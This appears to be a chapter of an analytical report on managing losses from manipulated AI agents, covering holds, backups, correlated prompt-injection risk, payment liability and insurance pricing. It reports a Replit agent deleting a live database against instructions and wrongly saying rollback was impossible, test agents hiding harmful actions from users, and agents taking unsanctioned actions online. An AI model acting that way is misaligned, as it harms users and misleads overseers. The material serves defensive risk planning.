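A hold is nearly useless if nobody checks the payments while it lasts. If staff compare payments with work orders only every 30 days, a 24-hour hold helps only with payments made on the last day before the check, about 3% of them. The company would do better to schedule a check before each release. Even a short hold would then let it stop every bad payment that the check can detect. Weekend hours should not count towards the hold if nobody is working, because an attacker can easily choose to act on a Friday evening.

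### The database deletion of July 2025

A deletion in July 2025, during a freeze on changes, shows how much depends on having a working undo and on people knowing about it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding service. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin saying he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do this.

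No attacker was involved, so this was an error, not a compromise. But planted text could have led the agent to run the same command, and Lemkin would have needed to undo it in the same way.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration with real data and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had no good basis for its answer. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's answer. An operator should practise restoring its data before an incident, and shouldn't rely on the agent that caused the damage to say whether recovery is possible.

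At the time, Replit used one database for both testing and live data. Within days, its chief executive announced separate databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current guide, *Production databases*, the agent can't modify the live database and can access its data only through a read-only copy. If someone removes the live database by mistake, Replit can recover it within seven days.

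The agent can still delete a table from the test database, and Replit applies that change to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and asks for approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning. Replit's ordinary rollback leaves databases unchanged by default, and restoring live data is a separate procedure. A user who learns this only during an emergency could lose time.

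### Why secrecy needs prevention

A hold or backup can't undo a disclosure once a stranger has read the private data. If the data was sent by email, the operator can delete its own copy and a cooperative recipient can promise to delete theirs, but nobody can check that no other copy exists or make the recipient forget the contents.

Passwords and access keys are a partial exception because the operator can replace them, which isn't possible with a diagnosis or a home address. Replacing them makes the stolen ones useless, but an attacker may use a key within minutes, and replacing it doesn't undo what the attacker has already done.

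The operator therefore has to stop a disclosure before it happens. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule under which an agent that has read anything in a session needs approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. In the 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the rule would have required approval every time. A simpler rule that required approval for every change, but not for reading, would have done so in only 18.

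All 11 additional cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The stricter rule required only nine more approvals than the simpler one over 1,209 ordinary runs. But both rules required about 1.6 approvals per run, and a person who approves requests that often may stop reading them. A short list of approved destinations would reduce the number of requests.

### Choosing a hold, a backup or prior approval

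An operator can choose a control by looking at where an action's effects end up and whether the action can wait.

| Type of action | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It changes only the operator's own data, which the operator can restore alone | A backup that the agent can't reach, kept for longer than the slowest likely detection | Rewriting product descriptions |
| It affects outsiders but can wait | A hold long enough for detection and response, with a check before release | Paying an invoice due next week |
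| It affects outsiders and can't wait, but the possible loss is small and purely financial | A spending cap, with losses charged to the loss budget | Buying a $20 part that the seller won't take back |
| It could disclose private data, give someone access or cause a large loss that nobody can reverse | A person's approval of the exact action, or no ability to take it | Emailing a medical file, or making someone an administrator |

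If an action fits more than one row, the operator should use the controls from all of them. For example, changing a supplier's bank details needs more than a backup. The firm can restore the old account number at any time, but that won't bring back money already sent to the new account. A person should therefore confirm the change by calling the supplier, on a phone number the firm already had, before the agent can pay the new account.

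## Where does the comparison with fraud and theft break down?

Card companies and shops can tolerate fraud and theft because most losses are small and separate, and the business that accepts them usually pays for them. But one attack on an agent can cause hundreds of losses at once, and some of the harm may fall on people who had no say in accepting the risk. Tighter limits on agents remove some of these differences, but others are reasons not to tolerate the loss at all.

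### One planted text, 400 orders

The purchasing agent's $2,500 monthly loss budget is based on the assumption that compromises happen independently. Suppose an attacker plants text on one supplier's page, and the agent reads that page while working on 400 orders. If the text works every time and the attacker takes the full $500 from each order, the company loses $200,000. That is 80 times its monthly budget and more than three times the $60,000 it saves each month by using the agent. It is also the most the company could survive losing.

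The company cannot see this risk from its average loss. At the assumed rates, the agent meets 100 attacked orders a month, and 2% of attacks succeed. If all those orders came from pages like this one, the agent would meet one such page every four months. If 2% of planted texts always worked and the rest never did, the company would lose $200,000 about once every 200 months, and its expected loss would still be $1,000 a month.

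| Measure | Independent compromises | One page, 400 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Expected monthly loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Months with no loss | 13.5% | 99.5% |
| 95% value at risk | $2,500 | $0 |
| 95% expected shortfall | About $2,725 | $20,000 |
| Chance of a $200,000 loss within ten years | Almost zero | 45% |

With the shared page, the company would probably go years without a loss and might conclude that its budget was too generous.

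Real attacks fall between the two columns. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them from 2025. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. At that rate, the supplier's page would cost the company about $100,000. One contestant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives further evidence that many agents can fail together. It reports that about 700 OpenAI test agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

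A daily limit of $5,000 on payments to new payees, counted across all the company's agents, would reduce the loss from the attack on the supplier's page. If the text redirected payments to the attacker's account, the software would refuse them after the first ten, and the company would lose $5,000 that day instead of $200,000. Ordinary orders would continue, because most of the roughly $53,000 the company spends each day goes to suppliers it has paid before, and those payments don't count towards the limit. If 3% of its 667 daily orders went to new suppliers, they would total about $1,600, which is within the limit.

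For this limit to work, an account has to stay "new" for some time, perhaps 30 days, or the attacker's account would stop counting as new after its first payment. A known supplier's changed bank details should count as a new payee. The first refused payment should alert a person, or the attacker can take another $5,000 the next day. The limit doesn't stop text that makes the agent over-order from an existing supplier, so the company still needs a cap on total spending.

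### Why more agents or more models may not spread the risk

An insurer that covers many unrelated houses needs a smaller reserve per house than one that covers a single house. Agents that share a model provide less of this benefit. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a paper by two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, model a group of agents that each suffer separate losses and one shared failure. They measure the reserve by expected shortfall. As the number of agents grows,

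**reserve per agent → *μ* + *Mp* / (1 − *τ*)**

Here *μ* is the average separate loss, *M* is the loss per agent from the shared failure, *p* is the chance of that failure, and *τ* is the confidence level, such as 95%. The formula applies when *p* is no greater than 1 − *τ*. Adding agents averages out the separate losses but leaves the second term unchanged. For the company as a whole, that term is the $20,000 in the table, calculated as $200,000 × 0.005 / 0.05.

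In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245. With 256 agents, the reserve fell to $153 per agent if they failed independently, but only to $782 if they shared a model. The inputs are illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the amounts.

The company could use several models, but this may protect it only modestly. In the contest, 44% to 81% of the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on each of the others. None of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Adding a weak model to a strong one therefore gives attackers an easier target and only partly protects against the best attacks.

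A second model is also an imperfect check on the first, because the two can share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program, and the versions' failures overlapped substantially. Ordinary software that compares an account number with a protected record doesn't share a model's weaknesses.

The same problem exists across companies. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold about 80% of the market for the underlying models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many customers at once.

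Planted text can also spread. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Copilot for Word that Håkon Måløy found. Hidden instructions in a source document could make the assistant copy them into the document it was writing, and from there they could spread to others. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem but had no fix for the whole class of attack.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the extent of such an outbreak depends on *β*, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. If *β* is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *β*) agents, which is ten when *β* is 0.9. If *β* is above 1, it can reach a share *S* of all agents, where

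***S* = 1 − *e*^(−*βS*)**

That share is about 18% when *β* is 1.1 and 80% when *β* is 2. An operator can reduce *β* by preventing agents from reading each other's free text. Dividing the agents into ten groups that share nothing would limit an outbreak that began in one group to a tenth of these shares, though an attacker could plant the text in several groups.

### Attackers who adapt

A tolerated rate of compromise is useful for planning only if it stays roughly constant. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the 1% of attacks that get through. He answers the common objection that no security measure is perfect by pointing out that the standard defence against SQL injection is perfect when programmers apply it correctly, and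 that fixing a mistake restores full protection. If that defence worked only 99% of the time, he writes, nothing online that relies on SQL databases would be safe.

Recent tests support the point about adaptation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks on an email assistant succeeded, but nearly all attacks succeeded when they came from a tester that adjusted them. Willison describes another case, in which Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to attack three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with auto mode on, and none succeeded. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked 80% of the time. It misled the agent about the files it was running and contained no instruction for the model to follow, so tests of planted instructions could easily have missed it.

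The history of card fraud is the best reply to Willison. Thieves adapt constantly, yet fraud on UK cards fell from 8.4 pence per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking trade body. The number of cases doubled to 3.8 million, but the average loss per case fell from about £340 to £158. Spammers also keep changing their messages, and filters still keep most spam out of inboxes.

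Banks improved their defences to achieve this. They stopped £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud in 2025, up from £986 million in 2016. Some criminals also turned to other methods. Losses from tricking people into sending bank transfers rose 19% in 2025 to £576 million, almost as much as card fraud. An operator that limits payments should therefore expect some attackers to try refunds or gift cards instead.

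A successful method also spreads faster in attacks on agents than in card fraud. A stolen card number gives access to one account, but a text that works against one copy of a model can work against every copy until someone blocks it. If attackers used a text that succeeded 80% of the time, the 100 monthly attacks on the purchasing agent would cost the company $40,000 instead of $1,000. If the number of attacks then doubled, the company would lose $80,000 a month, more than the agent saves.

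If each compromise costs $500, it would take 120 a month, 60 times the assumed rate, to cancel the agent's saving. Five compromises would use up the loss budget, so the budget gives an early warning if the company notices the losses.

Limits also affect how hard attackers try. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker's reward can grow with the number of agents that share a model, while the cost of finding a working attack stays the same. If finding one costs $20,000, an attacker with a 20% chance of taking $200,000 will profit on average. But if the new-payee limit and a quick response keep the total to $5,000, the attacker loses money even when the attack works.

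The 99% argument is therefore strongest where one successful attack can do unlimited or permanent damage. Willison's own position in 2026 was similar. After 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an assistant running on Opus 4.6 failed, he agreed that training had made such attacks much harder, but still advised against production systems in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

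### Harm without a price

A bank holds capital to absorb losses larger than those it expects in ordinary times. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can do the same for all the harm an agent might cause.

Their argument begins with the lack of a common unit. Bank losses are all in money, so one reserve can cover their sum. An agent might lose money, expose customer records and break a regulation in the same session, and there is no defensible way to convert all three into one unit. A company can choose a conversion rate anyway, but that makes a value judgement look like a measurement. If the company valued a leaked customer record at $200, the purchasing agent would look profitable until it leaked 300 records a month, which would cancel its $60,000 saving.

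Safeguards aren't interchangeable either. A bank can use any dollar of capital to cover any dollar of loss, but an operator can't use spare backups to prevent a leak or extra reviewers to restore a deleted database.

Finally, some harm, such as a data leak, is irreversible, and even a small chance of it adds up over many sessions. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, human review reduced the chance of an irreversible catastrophe to about 0.066% per session. At a million sessions a year, that would still mean about 660 catastrophes annually.

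Nagaraj and Lee also prove that only prevention, and no amount of review or rollback, can make this kind of harm acceptable. They assume that review never stops an irreversible action, which makes the proof weaker than it sounds. A person can stop a leak by reading an email before the agent sends it. The conclusion is sensible if prevention includes that kind of approval, but most of it follows from the assumption.

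Many losses don't have these problems, which is the best reply to the whole argument. The purchasing agent's losses are mostly in dollars, and the company can cover any of them from the same reserve. Nagaraj and Lee count a payment that nobody can recall as irreversible harm, yet a company that loses $500 this way can replace it with another $500. An operator should ask whether money would make up for the loss, as well as whether someone can undo the action. Nagaraj and Lee themselves treat expected harm as something an organisation can budget for. Their argument rules out a single reserve for every kind of harm, but not a budget for small financial losses.

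### Losses that fall on outsiders

A compromised agent can harm customers, suppliers and strangers who never accepted the rate.

Some test agents have already acted against strangers. Willison describes hacking exercises in July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access. Across 122 attempts, the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. One agent tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. No attacker had manipulated the agents, so these weren't compromises, but the maintainer hadn't agreed to bear any of the test's risk.

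Operators also have too little reason to prevent harm that spreads. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, companies whose compromised agents can infect one another all spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the number of others each can infect. A firm that sends out a self-copying document pays to clean up its own files but usually not its customers'.

People accept some risks from strangers without signing anything, such as when they cross a road. Safety rules and compensation make those risks tolerable, but compensation is often incomplete. UK Finance reports that victims of bank transfer scams got back £354 million of the £576 million they lost in 2025, so they bore almost 40% of the losses.

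An operator can partly meet this objection by budgeting for outsiders' losses in full, whether or not the law would make it pay. Suppose two orders are compromised each month, and each costs the company $500 and an innocent supplier $1,500. The company should plan for $4,000 a month instead of $1,000, and buy any protection that is worthwhile at the higher figure. This works only for losses that money can compensate, so it doesn't cover a leaked diagnosis.

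### Compromises that nobody notices

Every budget depends on a count of losses, and attackers have good reason to hide compromises. In most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. When attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, its message gave no sign of the action about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. A company that relied on such messages to detect compromises could miss between a quarter and half of them.

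Random audits are of limited help because compromises are rare. If two of the purchasing agent's 20,000 monthly orders are compromised, a full audit of 300 random orders has only a 3% chance of including either one. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 300 orders is consistent with a compromise rate of up to 1%, or 200 orders and $100,000 a month. To show that no more than four orders a month were compromised, auditors would need to check about 15,000 and find no compromises.

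UK Finance, too, can count only the fraud that banks identify and report, but cardholders' complaints help banks identify it. The purchasing company can create a similar check by having warehouse staff record every delivery and software compare those records with every payment. A payment to a fake supplier would then have no matching delivery. The check has to use records that the agent can't edit.

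The company can test this system by planting harmless fake compromises. If its checks catch 40 out of 50, it can estimate the total number of real compromises by dividing the number it finds by 0.8. If it finds two, the estimate is about 2.5. This will still be too low if real attackers hide their work better than the testers do.

Data theft is harder to count than financial theft because copying a file leaves the original in place. An operator may discover a leak only when someone uses the information, or may never discover it. The operator can't keep leaks within a budget if it can't count them reliably.

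### Which losses to budget for and which to prohibit

An operator can reasonably budget for a loss if money would make up for it, a limit across all agents keeps the total survivable, the operator compensates whoever suffers it, and someone would notice it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the operator should change the system until they all are, or remove the agent's ability to cause the loss.

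| Possible loss | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A $500 payment to a fake supplier | Budget | The company can replace the money, a shared limit caps the total, and a missing delivery reveals the loss |
| Hundreds of such payments in a day | Prohibit, using the shared limit | The company might not survive them |
| Small payments that nobody compares with deliveries | Prohibit until someone does | The company can't tell how much it is losing |
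| A customer's medical file sent to a stranger | Prohibit | Money can't restore the customer's privacy |
| Planted text passed on to customers in a document | Prohibit | The harm can spread beyond anything the company can measure or repay |

To prohibit a loss, the operator denies the agent access or has a person approve the exact action. Either safeguard can fail, but the operator should treat that failure differently from a budgeted loss. A $500 loss within the budget is an expected cost, and the agent can keep working while someone investigates. If even one medical file leaks, the agent should lose access to such files until someone repairs the safeguard. Willison's comparison with SQL injection fits this case well, since programmers treat each successful injection as a fault to fix, however rare.

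The operator should keep prohibitions narrow, because a ban on every message that might reveal something would make a customer service agent useless. For example, a clinic's agent could send appointment times to phone numbers already on file but have no access to diagnoses. A reminder sent to the wrong person would still reveal that someone has an appointment. That could be serious at a cancer clinic but trivial at an optician's, so the two might reasonably set different rules for the same message.

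## Who pays when a manipulated agent causes a loss?

Who bears each loss depends on law and contracts, though an operator can choose to budget for other people's losses in full. At the end of 2026, neither American nor British payment rules clearly assigned liability when someone manipulated an agent into sending money. Insurers had no history of settled claims on which to base prices.

### How the split changes the budget

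The purchasing agent shows how much the split matters. When 30% of attacks succeed without extra safeguards and the company bears every loss, it does best to spend about $2,870 a month on protection. If it could leave part of each loss with a bank or a supplier, the same formula would tell it to spend less:

| Company's share of each loss | Spending that is best for the company | Compromises per month | Losses to everyone | Safeguards and losses together |
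|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,870 | 7.7 | $3,870 | $6,750 |
| 50% | $1,740 | 11.0 | $5,480 | $7,220 |
| 25% | $940 | 15.5 | $7,750 | $8,680 |
| Less than 7% | $0 | 30 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

If the company bears 25% of the losses, its own monthly cost falls from $6,750 to about $2,900, but the total cost rises by more than $1,900. The company would also appear to be well within its loss budget, because the budget would count only a quarter of the damage.

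### Authorised, unauthorised or neither

Under payment law, who bears a loss usually depends first on whether the customer authorised the payment. If a thief uses a stolen card, the customer hasn't authorised the payment, and the bank refunds most or all of the money. If a fraudster poses as a builder and persuades the customer to send a deposit, the customer has authorised the payment and needs some other rule to get the money back.

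A manipulated agent fits neither case neatly. In its December 2026 commentary *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, describes a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. Hidden text in one invoice makes the agent use a fraudster's bank details. The commentary explains that UK law lets a customer consent to payments in advance, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised this one. The owner can reply that permission to pay an invoice doesn't cover following malicious instructions inside it.

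The UK's separate refund rule for scams is no clearer. It protects a customer whom a fraudster has manipulated, deceived or persuaded, but when an attack targets the customer's AI agent, the fraudster has deceived only the software.

RUSI distinguishes between letting an agent pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and letting it choose whom to pay. An operator that grants only the first permission, in writing, would have a better argument that a redirected payment was unauthorised. The rules don't settle whether it was, so the operator shouldn't count on a refund in its budget.

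### American rules for transfers and cards

In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. Its section *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR) limits a consumer's liability according to how quickly they report a lost or stolen card or code. A consumer who reports within two business days of learning of the loss or theft is liable for at most $50, and one who reports later is liable for at most $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days, there is no cap on their liability for transfers after that period that a report would have prevented.

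These rules are generous to careless people. A bank can't charge a consumer more for writing the PIN on the card, and card networks typically reduce the consumer's share of the loss to zero (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026).

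But the limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. The definition in eCFR excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or code to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* concludes that the law presumes a payment is authorised once a consumer gives an agent credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the question open, including when an attacker has compromised the agent.

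Who bears the loss can depend on whether the payment counts as authorised. Suppose planted text makes a shopping assistant send $800 to a fake shop. The consumer loses at most $50 if the payment is unauthorised and they report it promptly, but could lose all $800 if it is authorised. If the text instead made the assistant reveal the card number, and a thief then used it, the consumer would have a much stronger claim, because the thief never had permission to make the payment.

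Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if whoever made the payment lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". According to Mondaq, an agent that exceeds its instructions arguably has such authority, so the limit may not apply. The cardholder can still dispute a purchase that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This would help against a fake shop that ships nothing, but much less against a real shop that delivers an overpriced item. A consumer who lets an agent shop is therefore probably safer giving it a credit card than a debit card.

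Banks, by contrast, worry that they will have to pay for agents' mistakes. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a note from the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that this could happen because Regulation E makes banks responsible for incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones.

### The UK's refund rule

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the victim's bank must pay the refund within five business days, though it can pause that deadline in some cases. The bank that received the money then repays it half. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000. It can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer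 is vulnerable.

| | US electronic transfers | US credit cards | UK scam refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Transfers the consumer didn't authorise | Card use the cardholder didn't authorise | Transfers a fraudster tricked the customer into authorising |
| Most the customer loses on a covered payment | $50 or $500, with no cap on some transfers after 60 days | $50 | £100, plus anything above £85,000 |
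| Who bears the rest | The bank, which can often recover card losses from the shop | The card issuer, which can often recover them from the shop | The sending and receiving banks, half each |
| Main doubt about agents | Whether the consumer gave the agent the card or code | Whether the agent had apparent authority | Whether deceiving software counts |

If the rule covered an £800 payment by the small business's agent, the owner could lose £100 and each bank £350. If neither UK rule covered it, the owner would lose all £800.

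Larger operators can't use the scheme, because it protects only individuals, charities and very small businesses. The company with the purchasing agent, which spends $1.6 million a month, is far too big to qualify. The scheme also excludes international payments and cryptocurrency, so an attacker can avoid it by choosing where to send the money.

The UK scheme provides the best evidence that moving a loss changes how hard companies work to prevent it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the regulator, compared the scheme's first year with 2023. The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, while payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. The incentive changed most clearly for banks that receive stolen money, because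 the scheme made them owe half of each refund for the first time.

UK Finance's figures instead show an increase in claims for these scams in 2025, but UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when it happened. Victims of investment scams can take a long time to realise what has happened, so many claims closed in 2025 probably came from before the rule. Because of this delay, the evaluation also missed some scams from the rule's first year. All firms came under the rule at once, so there was no comparison group, and some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. The rule probably contributed to the 21% fall, but it may not explain all of it.

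Refunds could also make customers careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) has seen no sign that people are significantly less cautious, and banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. This evidence is weaker for businesses that use agents. Few people would risk being scammed because they might get a refund, but an operator sets its agent's permissions by comparing costs, and a guaranteed refund would directly affect that comparison.

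Making payment firms liable does not always give them a reason to act, either. Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme* reports that firms serving businesses often pass refund costs on to those customers, which removes the firms' incentive to improve.

### Records without a remedy

Some technology companies are trying to provide better evidence of what a user approved. When someone disputes a payment, the signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each party had. But Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) says in its headline that the protocol is "no help" when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

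Fortune gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require some agents to keep records of what they do for users, but it wouldn't expressly require records that connect all the companies involved.

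Even a complete record would establish only what happened, not who should pay. Wagman says no rule settles this when an agent stays within its spending limit but departs from its instructions. The companies now writing the technical standards are badly placed to write such a rule, because each would prefer another company to bear the loss.

Banks have made it fairly clear that they don't want to bear these losses. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that six major banks had raised concerns about fraud, privacy and payments. In October, according to RUSI, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". The same month, Royal Bank of Canada decided to block outside agents from its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*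 (2026). Banks have a financial interest in this position, but they also have a real technical problem. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that banks built their fraud checks for people, whereas an agent can use a customer's own credentials.

At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would give providers a reason to make models harder to manipulate. But if providers bore the whole loss, operators would have little reason to limit what their agents can pay.

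Wagman suggests placing each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chips, it did something similar by making the party that hadn't adopted them bear certain counterfeit losses. A comparable rule for agents might place the loss on the operator if it let its agent pay unverified accounts, and on the bank if it ignored a cap the operator had set. An investigator could check either of these facts, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model should have recognised a particular piece of planted text.

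Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering AI agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a consultation on the refund rule for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, but it doesn't list AI agents as a topic.

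### Turning an agent's log into a premium

Insurance could make an uncertain loss easier to plan for, provided that an insurer can price it. Xu and colleagues call their pricing method "trace-economic underwriting", because it estimates losses from the trace, or log, of what an agent did. The insured unit is one customer's use of an agent for one task. The method has five steps:

1. Software sorts each action in the log into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying.
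2. It scores the action by multiplying its irreversibility by a weighted sum of four other measures. These are how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the job it came, and how clearly the log would show that it caused a loss.
3. It blends the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions to get a score *R* for the whole job.
4. It converts *R* into a probability of failure, *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − 6*R*)). An insurer would adjust the two constants for each kind of work.
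5. It multiplies *p* by the likely size of the loss, then applies the terms of the policy.

In one example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then changes the records in a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. The repair scores 0.081 and the database change scores 0.621. Together they give an *R* of 0.29 and a failure probability of 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which is the sum of the expected loss, 5% of that loss, 0.3 times the expected shortfall, and a $50 fee.

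Few operators would pay that much to insure one database job. The researchers assume a human review costs a software company about $80, so it would be worth paying for if it removed just over 1% of the expected loss. A premium this high is useful mainly as a warning to change how the agent does the job.

### What the data can and cannot support

In a simulation of 25,000 jobs, the method's average pricing error was $569, compared with $17,700 for a single flat premium. Much of this accuracy comes from the simulation's design, because Xu and colleagues generated each agent's actions from a hidden failure probability, which the method then estimated from those actions. On 5,000 real coding runs, the score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

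Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules for assigning them are reasonable. The dollar amounts remain unconfirmed because there were no settled claims to check them against. The real logs came mostly from coding, and only 41 of the 1,000 in the main set represented customers in finance, where a manipulated agent could do some of the most expensive damage.

The method is also incomplete for pricing compromise. None of its five measures records whether the agent had read untrusted text, so two agents with identical logs would get the same score even if one read only internal files and the other read strangers' emails. An insurer would need to add the exposure rate and the attack success rate.

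Cheap insurance may not bring in enough to cover claims and administration. In the simulation, premiums that included 30% of the expected shortfall did so in only 23.8% of cases. Including all of the expected shortfall raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers found the insurance worth buying.

### What a policy would have to cover

In 2026 an operator couldn't assume that its existing insurance covered a manipulated agent. Xu and colleagues report that cyber and software policies mainly address breaches, outages and professional errors, and that AI providers often refuse responsibility for their customers' consequential losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* separates policies into those that expressly cover an AI risk, those that exclude it and those that don't mention it. Policies that don't mention the risk are the most likely to lead to disputes. If the purchasing agent paid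 a fake supplier with its own valid credential, an insurer could argue that no breach had occurred. Before relying on the policy, the company should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether it covers that case.

The terms determine which losses insurance helps with. Suppose the company's policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $150,000 limit, and the company bears 10% of the insured amount. An ordinary $500 compromise falls below the deductible, so the company bears the whole loss and keeps its full incentive to prevent it. If one planted text caused $200,000 of losses, the insurer would pay 90% of $150,000, or $135,000, and the company would lose the remaining $65,000, which it could survive.

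That calculation assumes the policy treats the attack as one event. If the policy treated each of the 400 bad orders as a separate claim, every claim would be smaller than the deductible and the insurer would pay nothing. An insurer may also limit or exclude coverage for failures that affect many customers at once. Xu and colleagues recommend this unless reinsurance or a public fund covers those losses. An attack on a widely used model could fall under such an exclusion.

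Xu and colleagues would insure only agents with a defined role, meaning fixed kinds of task, limited permissions and comparable past logs. The purchasing agent could qualify, but an assistant free to take on any job could not. An operator that wants insurance therefore has to limit its agent first and keep logs the agent can't alter, since the insurer will need them to price the policy and decide whether to pay a claim.

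## How much autonomy can an agent with a known compromise rate be given?

Insurers want an agent's permissions fixed before they will cover it, so an operator has to decide what the agent may do alone. That decision depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the compromise rate. An agent that attackers compromise once in 10,000 tasks can reasonably buy printer paper unsupervised, but perhaps not wire $50,000 to a stranger. The decision also depends on how much of a loss the operator could recover, and on whether a person asked to approve the action would notice anything wrong, since people in 2026 studies often didn't.

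### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The car industry also has a scale for self-driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what is left for the user to do.

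| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
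| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

The "operator" at level 1 is whoever uses the agent, not necessarily the person or firm that deployed it. Level numbers also differ between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant at level 2. A contract that mentions a "level 2 agent" should therefore name the scale.

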